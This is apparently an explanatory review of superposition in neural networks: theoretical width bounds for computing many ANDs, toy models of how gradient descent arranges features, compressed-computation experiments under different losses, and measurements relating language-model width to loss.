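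The argument still holds if the network makes some mistakes. Adler and Shavit use d' test inputs, each activating exactly one of the pairs. They keep only tasks that differ from one another on many of these inputs, so the network's answers identify the task even if some are wrong. If the network may be wrong on 10% of the test inputs, the requirement for a million outputs falls from 18.5 to 14.5 million bits.

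They also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, with a width of order √d' log d'. The simplest version assigns a random set of neurons to each output. Both inputs in that output's pair send a signal to the set, and a bias of −1 silences the neurons that receive only one signal. The network then averages the results, packs them into a new superposed code and removes the remaining noise, so errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. Inputs that feed many outputs need separate treatment. The width exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √(log d'), or about 4.5 for a million outputs.

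| Task | Active inputs | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Store d' features | a fixed number | log d' |
| All ANDs of d separate inputs | a fixed number | log⁸ d / ε² is enough |
| All ANDs of d superposed inputs | a fixed number | √d / ε² is enough, times powers of log d |
| Any ordered list of d' ANDs | at most 2 | √d' log d' is enough, √(d' log d') is necessary |

The third row is consistent with the lower bound in the fourth, though it seems to break it. There are about d²/2 pairs, so a width near √d is only about the fourth root of the number of ANDs. But computing all the pairs is one fixed task, so the network doesn't need to store a list of pairs. The reading weights determine which AND goes to which output, and they don't count toward the width.

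The order of the outputs matters less when the list contains a small share of the possible pairs, because choosing which pairs to include already takes about d' log d bits, up to a constant factor. When the list covers half of all pairs, that choice takes only about two bits per output. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their limits may be too strict for tasks where order is irrelevant.

### Superposition saves neurons, not bits

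The lower bound on bits holds whether or not a network uses superposition, so it also applies to a network with one neuron per AND. Each neuron in that network has two connections of weight 1 and a bias of −1, so only its choice of two inputs needs to be recorded. With a million inputs, this takes about 40 bits per AND. An architecture that can compute the ANDs for any ordered list of a million input pairs needs at least 38.9 bits per AND, so the network without superposition is within 3% of the minimum.

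That network needs a million neurons, though, and nearly all its possible weights are zero. Superposition stores the same information in a few much narrower layers where most weights are in use, which is much more efficient on hardware that multiplies whole matrices. On hardware that skipped every zero, one neuron per AND would take about two million additions per input, while Adler and Shavit's construction uses on the order of d' log² d' weights, or 400 million if the constant is 1. The same trade-off underlies Elhage and colleagues' doubts about the present architecture.

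If parameters or memory are the scarce resource, the theory therefore offers no large saving from cleverer sharing of neurons for these tasks.

### Does the bound limit pruning and distillation?

Adler and Shavit interpret their lower bound as a limit on how far one can compress a network by pruning it (deleting weights), quantizing it, or distilling it (training a smaller network to copy it) without losing accuracy.

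The theorem supports this only for an architecture that must remain able to perform every task in the family. A particular task may have a much shorter description. For example, if output i is the AND of inputs 2i − 1 and 2i, that one rule specifies all million outputs. Adler and Shavit say that the bound concerns what an architecture can express before training, not one trained model.

They suggest a way to extend it to language models, which is to train the same architecture on many different shufflings of one body of text. If every sufficiently different shuffling produced a different function, the weights would need enough bits to distinguish the shufflings. They don't attempt a proof. The premise cannot hold for the largest bodies of text. At about 10 bits per word, distinguishing every ordering of a trillion words would take around 10 trillion bits. A network with 100 billion weights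 of 16 bits each holds only 1.6 trillion, so it must learn the same function from many different orderings.

How far a trained network can shrink depends on how regular its function is. Memorised facts such as birthdays resemble a random list, while grammar has patterns that allow a shorter description. Direct measurements of pruning and quantization are better evidence of a network's compressibility than the bound is.

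### How much room "near-tight" leaves

Even for the tasks that the theorem covers, the lower and upper bounds are far apart. For a million outputs, the counting argument requires a width of at least 1,520 in one layer with 8-bit weights. The construction's formula gives a width of about 20,000 if its unknown constant is 1, which is 13 times the width and 170 times the number of weights. Shi and colleagues' 2026 comparison of published results still lists these two bounds.

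The construction also assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies its width by a factor of order k2ᵏ log d. At k = 20, k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million, so the construction is no longer near the lower bound, which assumes only two active inputs. Some limit on the number of active inputs is still needed. Adler and Shavit point out that without one, even slight superposition in a single layer would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

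The forum post *Circuits in Superposition 2* considers the more general task of fitting many small networks into one large one. If each small network has width c and only z of them are active on any input, about m²/(z²c²) of them fit into a network of width m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Like Adler and Shavit's bound, this grows with m². But together the small networks have only 1/z² as many weights as the large one, or 1% when ten are active. The factor is z² because every small network must work on every input. If only the average error has to be small, the factor is z. A better design might recover some of this loss, but nobody has shown that one exists. These estimates are hard to get right even for specialists, and the post corrects an earlier version that miscalculated how errors grow across layers.

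Some constants are now known exactly for a related problem. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how wide a stored vector with random feature directions must be if a separate threshold unit reads each AND. When d is vastly larger than k, the required width is between 2 and 16 times k ln d, depending on where the threshold lies and on the standard of success. Because the ANDs don't share units, the result doesn't tighten the bound on shared neurons.

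It does show that better choices can reduce the required width. When d = k⁴, a network with a threshold halfway between the two correct readings needs a width of 72 k ln k to get every output right with high probability. A slightly higher threshold reduces this to 50 k ln k, because the many inactive features produce the largest false signals. In simulations with 1,024 active features, the higher threshold got every output right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, compared with 2 for the halfway threshold at the same width. Gradient descent already adjusts thresholds, so it might find this improvement on its own. A different design, which first recovers the individual features and then computes the ANDs exactly, needs a width of only 18 k ln k.

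### What the bounds imply for trained networks

Layers can store exponentially many features, but the lower bound means that they can't compute exponentially many in any architecture that has to handle arbitrary lists of ANDs, however the features are arranged. This rules out one way in which a theory of superposition might have made networks much more efficient.

Trained networks may still be far from the limit. The upper bound comes from a network that people designed, and gradient descent may never find anything like it. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their method of routing pairs of inputs in small trained networks, but a network can use this method and still waste most of its neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trained a small network on the universal AND, describes its model as far from the theoretical limits because it restricted the number of neurons but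 allowed plenty of parameters.

Both theories also assume sparse features that are either on or off. Hänni and colleagues concede that their way of looking at computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". Comparing a real model with the bound would also require knowing how many features the model computes. Adler and Shavit cite researchers who found about twelve million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Because d' is so uncertain, no one can yet say whether a language model's width is close to the minimum or many times larger.

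## Toy models: how well gradient descent arranges stored features

Packing bounds limit what any arrangement of features can achieve, but they don't show which arrangement training reaches. Toy models can show this for stored features, because the experimenter chooses the features and can compare the trained loss with the loss of a better arrangement. In very small models, training can end at a loss 28% or 43% above the best known one. In models with thousands of features, separate runs agree almost exactly, and the overlaps between features come close to their theoretical minimum.

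### Phase diagrams

The idea that training finds good packings comes largely from experiments by Elhage and colleagues. In the smallest one, the toy autoencoder had to fit two features into one dimension. The first feature had an importance of 1, and they varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the probability p that a feature is active, from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the results of the other nine.

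A phase diagram of the results shows the outcome at each combination of sparsity and importance. Depending on the region, the model drops the second feature, drops the first, or stores both in opposite directions. The borders between regions are sharp, and they also appear when one calculates the loss of each arrangement directly.

A version of that calculation fits in a few lines. When both features are active, they partly cancel, and the model misreads each one by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6, where I is the importance of the second feature. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). If the second feature is no more important than the first, sharing is cheaper when

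p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

This threshold is 0.57 when the features matter equally and 0.16 when the second matters a tenth as much.

Comparing a few natural candidate arrangements can miss a better one. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the original experiments. McGrath calculates the loss exactly for the version without a bias and identifies another regime, in which two important and frequently active features point in the same direction.

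### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at 1, then dropped to 1/2 and remained there over a wide range. At 1/2, the features formed antipodal pairs (two features in exactly opposite directions). At other sparsities, they formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms, which are twisted boxes with eight corners. Different shapes often occupied subspaces at right angles to each other, so features in one shape did not interfere with those in another.

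The ReLU explains much of this because it removes negative interference. All overlaps in an antipodal pair, triangle or tetrahedron are negative, so these shapes store any single active feature without error. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps. Antipodal pairs reach this limit, which probably explains why the models used them so often. In a pentagon, neighbouring features overlap by +0.31, so the model needs a negative bias to suppress the false readings.

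Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model. Later work found that a different loss produces different shapes, which supports their suspicion.

### Feature capacity

Feature capacity measures what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. For a feature with direction wᵢ, it is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap lowers the figure. The capacities of all the features in a layer add up to at most m.

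For a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with squared overlaps of 0.095, and two at 144 degrees, with squared overlaps of 0.655. The denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 2/5. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
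| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Using all the capacity is only weak evidence of a good arrangement, though. If 16,384 features have random directions in 768 dimensions, their capacities add up to about 734, or 96% of the limit. In two dimensions, features arranged as a square, a pentagon or a hexagon all reach the limit, but the losses of these arrangements can differ by a factor of two.

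### Which features get a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a network should divide its capacity. They replaced the autoencoder with a model whose best solution they could calculate. The target is a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + … + v_d x_d², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has only m neurons, each of which squares its input. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

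(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j

The first term is the error in representing each feature's own contribution, and the second is interference. The number κ is the kurtosis, which for such features is the average of x⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. For example, a feature that is active with probability p, and then takes a random value from an interval centred on zero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which is 36 at p = 0.05. A higher kurtosis puts more weight on the first term, while the weight of the second stays at 2, so interference from overlap matters relatively less.

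Giving a feature more capacity lowers the loss at a rate of

2 [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

If κ is above 3, this rate falls as Cᵢ grows, so the best policy is to spread capacity until all features that share dimensions have the same rate. A feature important enough to stay above that common rate with a full dimension gets one to itself, and an unimportant feature that is below the rate even at zero capacity gets none. If κ is below 3, the rate rises as Cᵢ grows, and the m most important features take one dimension each. If κ is exactly 3, the two terms have equal weight, and the best solution is again to keep the m most important features.

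The range of importance over which features share dimensions can be wide. If λ is the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension, features share when their importance is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ. The lower limit is two thirds of λ for κ = 4 and about a seventeenth of λ for κ = 36.

When Scherlis and colleagues trained the model with six features and three neurons, the phase diagram agreed with the formula. The pattern was similar when they replaced the squaring with ReLU or GeLU, a smoother version of ReLU. In this setting, then, training left little to improve according to the theory. The shared features formed one large block in which all of them could overlap, rather than small polygons, but this arrangement uses capacity just as fully.

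### From partial to full representation

These experiments involve few features. *Emergent phases of superposition* covers the same autoencoder with 10,000 equally important features, of which k = 50 are active on average, at many widths.

A layer that stores m sparse, independent features without overlap can lower its loss by adding one more feature opposite another. With this study's feature values, drawn at random between 0 and 2, storing the extra feature removes 4p/3 − p² of squared error, while the new interference adds 4p²/3. Here p is 0.005, so the reduction is about 200 times the increase. The two are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57, which is also the threshold in the phase diagram for two equally important features.

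That does not mean that a narrow layer should store everything. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with almost none, although all the features had identical statistics. Wider models stored a larger fraction, until at a critical width they stored all of them. For these feature values, the theory gives a critical width of roughly

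m* ≈ k ln(d/k)

or about 265 in this case. Trained models with a width of 350 or more stored every feature.

The loss follows a different law on each side of the transition. Well below the critical width, dropped features dominate, and the mean squared error per feature is about 4k/(3d), however wide the layer is. Well above it, interference dominates, and the error is about

(2/3) · k² ln(d/k) / (md)

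Doubling the width then halves the error, while doubling the number of active features raises it almost fourfold. At the critical width, the second formula still gives an error half as large as dropping every feature would, so storing a feature becomes worthwhile at widths far smaller than the network needs to read it accurately.

The trained arrangements were very good by the measures available. In a variant that forced all directions to have the same length, the mean squared overlap reached its theoretical minimum at every setting tested. Training also skewed the interference so that large positive errors became rarer for the same total overlap, an improvement that mean squared overlap does not capture. Because ReLU removes negative errors, this skew brought the trained loss slightly below the prediction for bell-shaped interference.

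Ten runs from different random starts had losses too similar to tell apart on a plot, and training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 changed nothing. An unlucky start is therefore an unlikely source of loss at this scale. Every run could still have missed a better arrangement, since they all started from the same kind of random directions. Nobody has calculated the lowest possible loss for a model of this size, so the ratio of achieved loss to optimal loss is unknown.

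The models also adapted to features that differed in frequency. The loss fell when some features were moderately more frequent than others. According to the paper's calculation, this happens because frequent features take up more of the space, and the lengths of the trained directions changed as the calculation predicted. Training therefore seems to achieve at least part of the gain from giving common features more room.

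### Where training gets stuck

The clearest failures come from a model with six features and two dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived an exact formula for its loss when only one feature is active at a time. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. Their formula gives these losses:

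| Arrangement | Reading for each dropped feature | Loss | Ratio to hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two features dropped | zero | 0.1111 | 2.31 |
| Square, two features dropped | best constant | 0.0972 | 2.02 |
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | zero | 0.0687 | 1.43 |
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | best constant | 0.0618 | 1.28 |
| Hexagon | – | 0.0482 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues started many training runs with the features arranged close to a square. Some runs moved on to a pentagon and then learned the best constant to output for the dropped feature, but the researchers never saw a run move from a pentagon to the hexagon. These runs used 1,000 training examples, which was enough data to favour the hexagon. When the researchers instead sampled weights at random according to how well the weights explained the data, the samples shifted from pentagons to hexagons once there were 600 to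 700 examples.

The loss formula shows why gradient descent gets stuck at the better pentagon. Suppose training gives the dropped feature a very short direction. The reading for that feature improves a little, but it also picks up interference from the other five, which raises the loss by about twice as much as the improvement lowers it. Every small step towards storing the sixth feature therefore raises the loss. To reach the hexagon, training would have to move the other five features as well.

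The pentagon that outputs zero for the dropped feature has a different problem. The feature's bias is negative, so ReLU outputs zero on every input and passes no gradient back. The dropped features in the large models of *Emergent phases of superposition* also ended up with negative biases instead of the best constant, but there it hardly matters. With 50 of 10,000 features active, the error on a dropped feature is only 1.004 times the minimum, compared with 1.14 times in the six-feature model.

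These experiments don't show how often ordinary training fails, because Chen and colleagues chose starting points to make the transitions visible. Elhage and colleagues did remark that their own models would not arrange six independent features in a hexagon, but the features in those models were sometimes active together, which may have made the hexagon a worse arrangement.

They also saw runs get stuck in the wrong shape in a model with five features. When one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature dropped, and gradient descent had trouble moving between the two shapes. For another small model, with ten features and five ReLU neurons, they trained 1,000 copies at each sparsity and displayed only the best. The typical copy was often similar to the best one, but they didn't report the losses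 needed to calculate a ratio. Published pictures of perfect polygons therefore show what gradient descent can find in many attempts, which is a more generous test than a single run.

Training can also make features share a neuron unnecessarily. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random initial weights can draw several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. Such sharing would be common even with many spare neurons. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron on average, and the chance of no sharing would be below 1%.

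This "incidental polysemanticity" means that training doesn't always use spare width, but the loss may barely increase. If two rare features push a shared neuron in opposite directions, a ReLU readout can still separate them whenever only one is active.

### When features help one another

The features above were independent, so any overlap that ReLU cannot remove is harmful. But overlap can improve the readings of features that often occur together, like "Christmas" and "December".

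Suppose again that two features share one dimension, and each is either on or off and is on with probability p. Let c be the probability that the second is on when the first is. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel whenever both are on, and the expected squared error is 2pc. If they instead point the same way, with each direction scaled so that both readings equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, both readings are exactly right when both features are on. When only one is on, both readings are ½, so the expected squared error is p(1 − c).

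With p = 0.05 and independent features, storing the features in opposite directions gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.0475 for storing them in the same direction. If c rises to 0.9, the same direction is better, with an error of 0.005 compared with 0.09. The two arrangements have equal error at c = 1/3. Squared overlap is at its maximum in both arrangements, so a measure based on it cannot distinguish them.

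Elhage and colleagues observed similar behaviour in training. When there was room, their models put correlated features at right angles. When there wasn't, the models put correlated features side by side and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. In one experiment, three pairs of features shared two dimensions, and the two features in each pair were always active together. When the features were active on at most about 5% of inputs, the model stored all six. As they became more frequent, the pairs merged one after another into single directions, and above about 25% all three had merged. Merging keeps what the two features have in common and discards the difference between them. In another experiment, however, Elhage and colleagues attributed a merged pair to a failure of optimization.

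According to Shi and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which correlated features help reconstruct one another. When width was scarce or training included weight decay, their models arranged features in clusters and circles that resemble structures reported in language models. These arrangements look poor if judged by how close to perpendicular the features are, but they suit the data better than a more even spread would.

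A language model may not be wasting any width even if its feature directions overlap more than the theoretical minimum, since a model that reaches the minimum may be missing a lower loss available from exploiting correlations between features. A fair test would compare a model's loss with the lowest loss possible on the same data at the same width. That requires knowing how often each combination of features occurs, which experimenters can choose in a toy model but nobody knows for natural language.

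## Toy models: whether gradient descent learns to share neurons for computation

A network that stores features well may still not share neurons when computing something new. In toy models with one hidden layer, sharing has depended on the training loss. Networks with 50 neurons, trained to compute 100 functions, computed 50 and ignored the rest when the loss was squared error, but computed all 100 approximately when the loss was the fourth power of the error.

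Elhage and colleagues looked for neuron sharing in 2022. A network that only has to reproduce its inputs gains nothing from a hidden ReLU layer, so they switched the target to the absolute value, which requires one. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature takes two neurons without sharing.

### A network that beat its baseline

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, called compressed computation, to try out methods that split a network's weights into interpretable parts. Each of 100 inputs is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The network must output the ReLU of every input, but it has only 50 ReLU neurons, each of which can compute only one of these functions exactly.

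The simplest strategy is to compute 50 functions exactly and output zero for the rest. An active feature is positive half the time, and the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so dropping a feature gives an average loss of 1/6 when it is active. Averaged over all 100 features, the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. When features were rare, the trained network had a lower loss than this baseline. It also gave every feature around 70% of the correct response, using a combination of neurons for each, which looked like computation in superposition.

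### The mixing term

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The original network first gives each input a random direction of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions, using a fixed table E. The neurons read from this space and add their results to it, and the transpose Eᵀ then reads out the 100 outputs. The inputs themselves also remain in the space, so the target is x + ReLU(x). If N(x) is what the neurons add, then

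output = Eᵀ(Ex + N(x)) = EᵀEx + EᵀN(x)

With perpendicular directions, EᵀE would be the identity matrix I, and the first term would supply exactly the x in the target. But random directions overlap slightly, so EᵀE = I − M. The matrix M has zeros on its diagonal, and its other entries are the overlaps with their signs reversed, typically about 0.03 in size. To hit the target, the neurons must therefore produce

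EᵀN(x) = ReLU(x) + Mx

The term Mx mixes every input into the targets of the others, which nobody had intended.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain one-layer network on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them change M. With the original M they reproduced the earlier results, and a random M had a similar effect. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the baseline on rare features. The advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. When they removed the mixing from a trained network and continued training, its loss immediately returned to the baseline, so the mixing had not simply led training to a better solution.

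Mixing helps because it makes some parts of the target larger than others. For inputs with one active feature, a linear readout from 50 neurons can cover only 50 of the 100 output dimensions. Every choice of 50 leaves the same squared error without mixing, but with mixing the network can cover the 50 largest and drop the 50 smallest. The trained weights did roughly this, preserving about 50 main directions of I + M and strongly weakening the others. By a rough calculation, this strategy has a loss of about 0.065, well below 0.0833.

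### Why squared error does not reward sharing

In the simplest case of the control with M = 0, gradient descent did not miss a better, shared solution, because no solution with lower squared error exists. It could have missed one in other cases.

Suppose that one feature is active, with the value 1. If the network drops half the features, the total error is 0 for a feature it computes and 1 for a feature it drops, or ½ on average, whatever power the loss uses. If it instead shares its neurons evenly, let g be its output for the active feature. At best, the other 99 outputs then each have an error of size g/√99, which follows from the Welch bound for 100 directions in 50 dimensions. With a loss that raises errors to the power q, the total is

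(1 − g)^q + 99 (g/√99)^q

For squared error this equals (1 − g)² + g², which is smallest at g = ½, where it is also ½.

| Power of the error | Loss from dropping half | Loss from even sharing | Best g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.82 |

Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. This leaves the squared error exactly the same as dropping features, but gives a lower loss when errors are raised to a higher power. No other use of the 50 neurons can bring the squared error below ½ on these inputs, unless the network can also add constants to its outputs. When several features are active, dropping features probably gives a lower squared error than sharing, because a negative input can cancel a positive one if they share a neuron, which can't happen in a dedicated neuron.

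The tie does not apply to the toy autoencoder, because its output ReLU removes many small errors before the loss is computed. The compressed-computation network has no ReLU after its linear readout.

### What the network learns under a different loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing term and varied the power to which the loss raises the error. Each input was active 2% of the time, so two were active on average. Under squared error, the network computed only half of the 100 functions. Under powers of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it spread the error almost evenly over all of them. The standard deviation of the error across functions was 3% to 5% of the mean, compared with 100% under squared error.

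With a fourth-power loss, dropping half the features gives a loss about 28 times the trained network's, or 26 times with the best constant output for the dropped features. A random network's loss is 56 times the trained network's. The idealised calculation above gives a larger advantage over dropping, about 89 times, but it assumes perfectly even overlaps and one active feature.

Two other measurements agree well with the calculation. The trained network's output for a single positive input is about 0.81 times the correct value, close to the predicted 0.82. The calculation also implies that this much sharing raises the squared error by 42% compared with dropping half the features. In a separate set of networks, Borobia and colleagues measured a squared error of 0.00119 after fourth-power training and 0.00083 after squared-error training, so sharing made these networks 43% worse by the standard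 measure.

The trained network gives each feature a code, a set of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. Each feature has large positive weights into the neurons in its code, averaging 0.34, and small negative weights into the rest, averaging −0.02. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. For pairs of features whose codes have the same length, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activity that one feature produced and placed it on the other feature's neurons. In every case, the largest output was for the feature whose neurons were used, so the set of active neurons, rather than their exact levels of activity, identifies the feature. The code resembles the random sparse connections of the universal-AND construction, although here the functions are ReLUs of single inputs.

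To test how good the learned code is, they built networks from hand-designed codes, each with just three adjustable numbers: the large weight, the small weight and the readout scale.

| Which neurons serve which feature | Weights | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | three numbers | 1.90 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | three numbers | 1.36 |
| Evenly balanced | three numbers | 1.67 |
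| Evenly balanced, with overlaps reduced | three numbers | 1.12 |
| As learned | three numbers | 1.13 |
| As learned | as learned | 1 |

No design beat the trained network, which supports the premise that gradient descent packs features well for the loss it is given. But the network's assignment of neurons to features was no better than the best hand-made one, and its advantage came from adjusting individual weights in ways that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. They also point to concurrent work by Gibson (2026), who trained one-layer networks to identify which inputs were active. Those networks also learned binary codes and outperformed the designed alternatives.

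A comparison with random codes is less favorable. Borobia and colleagues trained networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features, then calculated how many features could be active at once before a linear rule could no longer reliably detect every feature. After fourth-power training, this limit rose from about 4 features at width 50 to about 10 at width 400, compared with about 3 and about 8 for untrained random codes. After squared-error training, it never exceeded one. The measure underlying the limit was 42% higher for the fourth-power code than for the random one at width 50, but only 18% higher at width 400. This shrinking advantage may reflect too little training, since the larger networks had no more training steps than the smaller ones.

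### Which loss resembles language-model training

Fourth-power error is an unusual choice, so it matters which side of this divide a language model's loss falls on. Linda and Phil, who give only their first names in a forum post, compared four losses. They trained linear networks to copy three, four or five on-off features through two neurons, with five runs for each setting. With one active feature at a time, they found the following:

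- Squared error produced no consistent arrangement, and two features often ended up in nearly the same direction.
- Fourth-power error consistently spread the features out. It penalises positive and negative interference equally, so the network avoided both.
- Binary cross-entropy, which scores each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction, spread out three features. With four or five, the network represented two at roughly right angles and neglected the others.
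- Cross-entropy, which scores the probability that the network gives to the one correct answer, produced the clearest superposition.

With two active features, none of the losses gave a clean pattern. Linda and Phil suspected that, with one active feature, every arrangement that uses all the neurons has the same squared error. The earlier result on linear probes confirms this.

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the one correct next token at each position. Small readings for wrong answers barely affect this loss as long as the correct answer's reading is clearly the largest. For example, suppose five features point to the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions, and the correct one has a reading of 10. Its two neighbours have readings of about 3.1, and the other two about −8.1. Converting these readings to probabilities gives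 the correct answer 99.8%, for a loss of 0.002. If the network instead represents two of the features perfectly and cannot tell the other three apart, its average loss is at least 0.66.

The standard loss for language models strongly rewards overlap at the output layer. This is consistent with the strong superposition that Liu and colleagues inferred from real output layers. The squared-error result is therefore poor evidence that language models don't share neurons.

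It is less clear what the loss rewards inside the network. Ordinary training does not directly score hidden features by squared error, fourth-power error or cross-entropy, so an error in a hidden feature matters only through its effect on later layers and finally on the predicted token. Training may favour sharing neurons if those layers suppress small errors, or dedicated neurons if small errors accumulate. Linda and Phil's test cannot settle this because it covers storage with a linear readout, not the computation of new functions.

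### Codes in networks trained on Boolean formulas

Some networks share neurons between computations even when they have enough to give each computation its own. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks with binary cross-entropy to decide whether a logical formula is true. One formula divides 16 on-off inputs into eight pairs and is true if both inputs in at least one pair are on. The network had 16 hidden neurons, twice as many as it needed to give each pair its own.

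Training produced overlapping codes instead. In the neurons that supplied evidence for "true", the two members of a pair had nearly identical weights and the biases were negative, so these neurons responded strongly only when both members were on. One pair used six neurons and another used four, while a single neuron served four pairs. Adler and colleagues call the set of neurons that a pair uses a feature channel. Adler and Shavit had used the same routing method in their hand-built construction. Other neurons supplied evidence for "false" by responding when only one member of a pair was on.

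Adler and colleagues suspect that sharing arises here because solutions with shared neurons greatly outnumber those with dedicated neurons, so gradient descent is more likely to reach a solution with shared neurons and stay there. They have not tested this explanation. If it is right, networks can learn to share neurons without a shortage of neurons or a reward for sharing in the loss.

Adler and colleagues also measured how many clauses a network can handle. Each formula had between 2 and 64 clauses, and each clause required four particular inputs out of 32 to be on. In networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons, errors began to build up when the number of clauses reached roughly the number of neurons. So these networks shared neurons but did not accurately compute more functions than they had neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that the networks didn't really achieve superposition here.

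Counting positive weights explains the limit. About half of the m neurons provided evidence for "true", and about half of their 32 input weights were positive, which makes 8m positive weights. Each clause uses four of these weights in every neuron of its code. If codes rarely share weights, each of k clauses can have about 2m/k neurons. For 32 neurons and 32 clauses this is 2, and the trained networks averaged almost exactly 2. Errors appeared once the average fell below about 1.5 to 2, and the networks showed no sign of switching to another method.

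Training had therefore reached the capacity limit of the method it had found. Specifying 32 random clauses of this kind takes about 367 bits, and the network has 1,089 weights and biases, so it began to fail at about a third of a bit per parameter. The figure is similar for the other two sizes. By this count, a much better method could exist, although a single hidden layer may be unable to implement it. The limit also depends on the task. Adler and colleagues report that networks can handle many more clauses when each clause has only two inputs, because more of the codes can then use the same weights.

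### From one layer to a language model

The change from squared to fourth-power error is a clear case of the objective gap, since the width, architecture and number of features stayed the same. Under squared error, gradient descent did not use the network's ability to share neurons, but the network still came close to the best possible score on that loss. Changing the loss was an improvement only if many small errors are better than a few large ones, and a language model's developers would have to show that this is true of their task before they could gain from a similar change.

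These experiments also make sharing easier to study than it is in a language model. The features are independent and equally important, the experimenter specifies every function, and the loss scores each function directly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim saw a similarly even spread of errors with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, but they did not check whether the network had learned the same kind of code at that size. When they compressed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions before the neurons, which is closer to a real network, the errors became less even, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean.

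The largest unknown is how depth affects these results. Hänni and colleagues' theory needs layers that clean up errors between the layers that compute, and these one-layer networks could not have learned them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether networks still share neurons when several layers and bottlenecks are stacked, and whether training produces anything like those cleaning layers.

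## Measurements on language models: overlap, width and loss

Nobody knows the lowest loss that a language model's width allows, so researchers have measured quantities that superposition should affect, such as how fast the loss falls as models get wider. The results are good evidence that language models use superposition but weak evidence that they use it near-optimally. They also suggest that packing features more efficiently would not make the loss fall faster with width, though it might lower the loss at every width.

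### Weight decay as a dial for superposition

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed account. They trained the toy autoencoder with 1,000 features at widths from 10 to 100, and a larger version with 10,240 features at widths up to 1,024. On average, one feature was active per input. In most experiments, the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, where α ranged from 0 (all features equally common) to 2 (extremely uneven).

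Weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. A direction survives decay only if the gradient offsets the shrinkage, so strong decay removes the rarer features, while weak decay or a push towards unit length keeps nearly all of them.

In the weak regime, where the models represented about m features, the loss came almost entirely from the features they dropped. The loss was close to 4/3 times the total frequency of those features, because the average squared value of an active feature in this model is 4/3. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If their exponent α is above 1, the total frequency of all features beyond the m-th scales roughly as m^(−(α−1)), and so does the loss. At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

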